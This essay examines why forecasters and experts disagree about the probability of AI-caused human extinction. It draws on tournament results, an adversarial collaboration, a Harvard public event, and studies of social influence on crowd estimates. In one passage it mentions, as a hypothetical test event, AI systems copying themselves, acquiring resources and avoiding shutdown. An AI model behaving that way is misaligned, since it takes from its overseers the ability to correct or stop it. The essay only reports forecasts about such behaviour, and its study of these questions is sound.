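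The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. Some participants suggested reasons in the comments below it. One found long written threads a poor way to discuss such complicated subjects, and another wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so many experts probably missed much of the exchange.

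Another possible reason, suggested by Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, is that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, especially on questions about the distant future, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. In support, they note that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run.

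That pattern can also be explained without bias. Karger noted in the interview that a flat line and an exponential curve look much the same near the start, so two people can expect very different futures and still agree about the next few years. A lasting gap doesn't require bias either, because people who interpret the same evidence in the same way stay equally far apart in log-odds.

The most worried participants also overestimated how worried other people were. Among the AI experts, the five who best predicted others' forecasts had a median forecast of only 0.24% for extinction. Conformity can pull people only towards what they believe others think, so someone who wrongly thinks that most colleagues share their view feels little pressure to change it.

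### Checking the short-range forecasts

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, experts who answered questions in their own field and superforecasters were almost equally accurate.

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Across four tests of AI ability, experts had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome that experts had put at 8.6% and superforecasters at 2.3%. But both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts were further off.

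Accuracy on the 38 questions had no significant correlation with beliefs about long-term risk, so these results don't show that either the worried or the unworried are better forecasters. But a person who underestimated AI progress may still have a reason to raise their estimate of the risk. After the tournament, the institute asked some participants to suppose that AI able to replace human labour arrives by 2070. Hadshar compares their median estimates for human extinction by 2100 under that assumption with their ordinary estimates for extinction from AI.

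| Group | Ordinary estimate | If such AI arrives by 2070 | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain experts | 2% | 6% | +0.50 |
| Superforecasters | 0.225% | 1% | +0.65 |

The two questions defined extinction slightly differently, and only about 20 experts answered them. Even so, the result is close to what shared evidence should produce, which is that both groups would move in the same direction by similar distances in log-odds. But their estimates would not appear to converge, because the gap would grow from about 1.8 to 5 percentage points. Both medians would still be below the 10–25% band.

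### Pairing worried people with sceptics

One response to the tournament was that participants had too many subjects to examine any of them thoroughly. The institute therefore ran a smaller project on AI alone in April and May 2023. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, which brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics.

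The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had given low estimates in the tournament. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and other people in effective altruism recommended the worried participants. Over eight weeks, the two sides read background material, argued online and met on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

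| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median before | Median after | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% | −0.12 |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | +0.08 |

The gap shrank by a fifth in percentage points and by about 8% in log-odds. Even this reduction may overstate the effect of the debate, because many participants did not attribute their changes to arguments they had heard. The institute had also chosen people who strongly disagreed, and such people would tend to give slightly less extreme answers the second time anyway.

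One way to judge the size of these changes is by the weight each side would have had to give the other side's median to produce them. For the sceptics, that weight is less than 0.1% if they averaged percentages and about 3% if they averaged log-odds. For the worried participants, the corresponding weights are 20% and 5%. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining disagreement well, because each group could summarise the other's arguments accurately.

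The medians resemble the popular picture of the p(doom) debate, with one group in the 10–25% band and another near zero. This split existed from the start, when the worried group was at the upper edge of the band and the sceptics were far below it. The worried group's median fell during the project, even though public alarm about AI was growing quickly at the time, in the spring of 2023.

### Events by 2030 and basic outlook

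The two sides also looked for events by 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they found was METR or a similar organisation concluding that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics saw only about a 1% chance of this, but Karger said that it would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%. On a log-odds scale, that tenfold rise is about twice the width of the 10–25% band. If it didn't happen, the worried group would become less worried.

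Neither side expected the answer to bring them much closer, because the sceptics considered such a finding so unlikely. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that answering one of the top questions would narrow the gap for the median pair by about 1.2 of 22.7 points, or roughly 5%.

The 5% is for a single question, so it doesn't imply that basic outlook accounts for the other 95%. Several surprising events together could have a much larger effect. The institute did not ask about combinations because 30 questions have too many possible sets of answers. People may also be bad at predicting how they would react. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the 2030 questions they examined do not explain most of the disagreement, but they don't estimate how much of it comes from basic outlook.

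The study describes how the two groups' outlooks differed. The sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly, so rapid human extinction is unlikely. The worried group started from what humans have done to less intelligent species, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents, and put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. One commenter objected that this trust may not be a general habit of mind, since anyone who predicts a break with the past has to argue for it, while a sceptic can point to the historical record.

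Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought that AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in almost all economically relevant fields by 2100 (the median probability was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the worried group). But the median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among the worried group and 2450 among the sceptics. Over the next thousand years, the worried group put the chance of extinction or another very bad outcome from AI, such as a collapse in population or well-being, at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. Both figures are above the 10–25% band, and they are only 0.19 units of log-odds apart.

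Another good predictor of whether people on either side would change their estimates was whether their peers did. People would be following those who already think like them, whether out of reasonable deference or a wish to conform, so one whole side could change its estimates together without moving closer to the other.

Such stubbornness also occurs outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scientists who had worked on joint studies with people who disagreed with them, and found that about 34% reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none, and 41% gave more complicated answers.

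### An evening at Harvard

A much shorter event, held at Harvard on 11 March 2026, changed more minds. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He then spent 35 minutes in conversation with the physicist Greg Kestin, who put counterarguments to him, and took questions from the audience. Soares and Kestin also wrote the study of the event, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

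About 180 people attended, and 89 completed identical anonymous surveys before and after. They chose from seven ranges of probability. The median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%, and the mean, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people chose a higher range, six chose a lower one, and 54 did not change their answer.

| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change (points) |
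|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

These people's estimates moved away from the 10–25% band. They also diverged from each other in one respect. Before the event, familiarity with the subject made no significant difference to people's estimates, but afterwards the newcomers were more worried than the experts. People can therefore come to disagree after hearing the same argument, if it is new to only some of them.

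The fall in the experts' estimates is very uncertain, since it comes from two people out of ten. The results for the others are also hard to generalise, because the audience was self-selected and half of those present did not complete both surveys. People who had just heard a persuasive speaker may have felt that a higher answer was expected, although the survey was anonymous. No comparison group heard a different speaker, such as a sceptic, who might have lowered newcomers' estimates.

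Participants also became more confident, by an average of 0.3 points on a five-point scale across the whole audience and 0.8 among those who had known little about the subject. An hour of discussion may well have helped them understand the arguments, but it can't have given them much evidence about whether Soares is right.

### Seeing other people's answers

Psychologists have studied social influence mostly with factual questions, where they can check whether people's revised answers are more accurate. Lorenz and Rauhut (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, had 144 people answer such questions and then reconsider. Some saw the average of other people's answers or each individual answer, while a control group saw neither.

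Bownds (2011), in *Social influence undermines “The Wisdom of Crowds”*, quotes a study in which seeing other people's answers narrowed the spread without making the group's average more accurate. People also became more confident as their answers converged, and the true value moved towards the edge of the range of answers.

To see why the second effect matters, suppose five people estimate a city's population at 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10 million, and the truth is 6 million. After hearing one another's answers, they change their estimates to 3, 3, 3.5, 4 and 5 million. An outsider who saw only the revised estimates would think the group knew the population fairly precisely, although the true figure is now outside the range of those estimates.

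Other researchers doubted that influence is generally harmful. *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy* (2014) challenged the result, citing earlier work in which feedback in the form of statistics or arguments had improved accuracy. In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) found that the effect depends on who sees whose answers. They randomly assigned people to a control group, a decentralised network in which no one had much more influence than anyone else, or a centralised network in which many people saw the answers of the same central person.

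Northwestern University's *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?* reports that group estimates of quantities such as the calories in food became more accurate in decentralised networks and less accurate in centralised ones. Discussion helps if the people with the best answers are the least willing to change them. Suppose the truth is 100 and three people say 95, 60 and 40, for an average of 65. If the first person keeps their estimate and the other two move halfway to the average, the new average is 70. If the person who said 40 keeps their estimate instead and the other two move halfway, the average falls to about 61.

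Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*. They found that the structure of the network matters only in combination with how people's first answers are distributed. In *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation*, Moussaïd, Kämmer and colleagues (2013) showed 59 people another person's answer and how confident that person was. In a model that fitted their results, a group's opinions could converge or split over repeated exchanges.

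### Why quiz answers narrow and views on AI don't

People's answers to quiz questions move closer together after they see just a few of other people's answers, but after months of argument about AI, estimates were almost as far apart in log-odds as before. The tournament's participants exchanged thousands of forecasts as well as arguments, so a lack of exposure to other people's figures can't explain the difference.

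Prior commitment is a more likely explanation. Few people have a firm opinion about the population of a city they have never visited, so another person's guess is useful and easy to accept. Many of the tournament's AI experts had spent years on the subject, and the superforecasters had general views about how often the world changes suddenly. The Harvard results fit this explanation, since the people who knew least revised their estimates most. However, the studies differ in several ways at once, including the subject, the participants and the time they had. A proper test would ask everyone the same questions and give people with and without firm views either numbers, arguments or both.

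This suggests that social conformity has a strong effect on people who are choosing their first p(doom) and a weak one on people who already have one. New entrants to the debate could settle near a familiar 10% or 20% while the people who made those figures familiar keep their own estimates. The experiments are less informative about conformity in what people say, because the participants had little reason to hide what they thought; one described his teammates as mostly anonymous usernames.

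Arguments that both sides understood did very little to bring them together. But the sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds, and AI has advanced a great deal since then. The institute's two projects ended in 2022 and 2023, so neither could measure the effect of those advances.

### Public figures and paid participants

Prominent people have less reason than the tournament's participants to engage with their opponents. Nobody pays Yann LeCun to persuade Roman Yampolskiy or predict his forecast, and neither has to write a reply that the other finds useful. They also have public positions, and sometimes companies or campaigns, to defend, so changing an estimate could harm them more than it would harm an anonymous forecaster. If paid participants barely changed their estimates, argument alone is unlikely to have brought many prominent people into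 the 10–25% range.

Geoffrey Hinton may be an exception. In his public range of 10–20%, he seems to give most of the weight to other people's views, far more than either side gave the other's in the institute's project. But he was averaging the views of people he knows and respects, whereas the project's participants were dealing with strangers from an opposing group.

Government Executive's *Groups Are Often Smarter Without ‘Opinion Leaders’* (2017) describes the centralised groups in Becker's experiment in terms of opinion leaders. The public debate about p(doom) looks much more like those groups than like the decentralised ones. Millions of people hear Hinton's or Dario Amodei's figure, but very few of them influence it. If the leaders' figures are wrong, everyone who copies them will be wrong in the same direction.

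Many public figures prepare their estimates much less than the tournament participants did. One participant noted that an initial forecast had taken about 90 minutes. Karger contrasted the tournament with a podcast on which a *New York Times* journalist asked Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, for the probability that AI would cause human extinction. As Karger recalled, Khan said that she had to be an optimist and would lean towards a lower risk. When the journalist asked whether that meant zero, she said maybe 15%. That is five times the AI experts' final median for extinction and about 40 times the superforecasters'.
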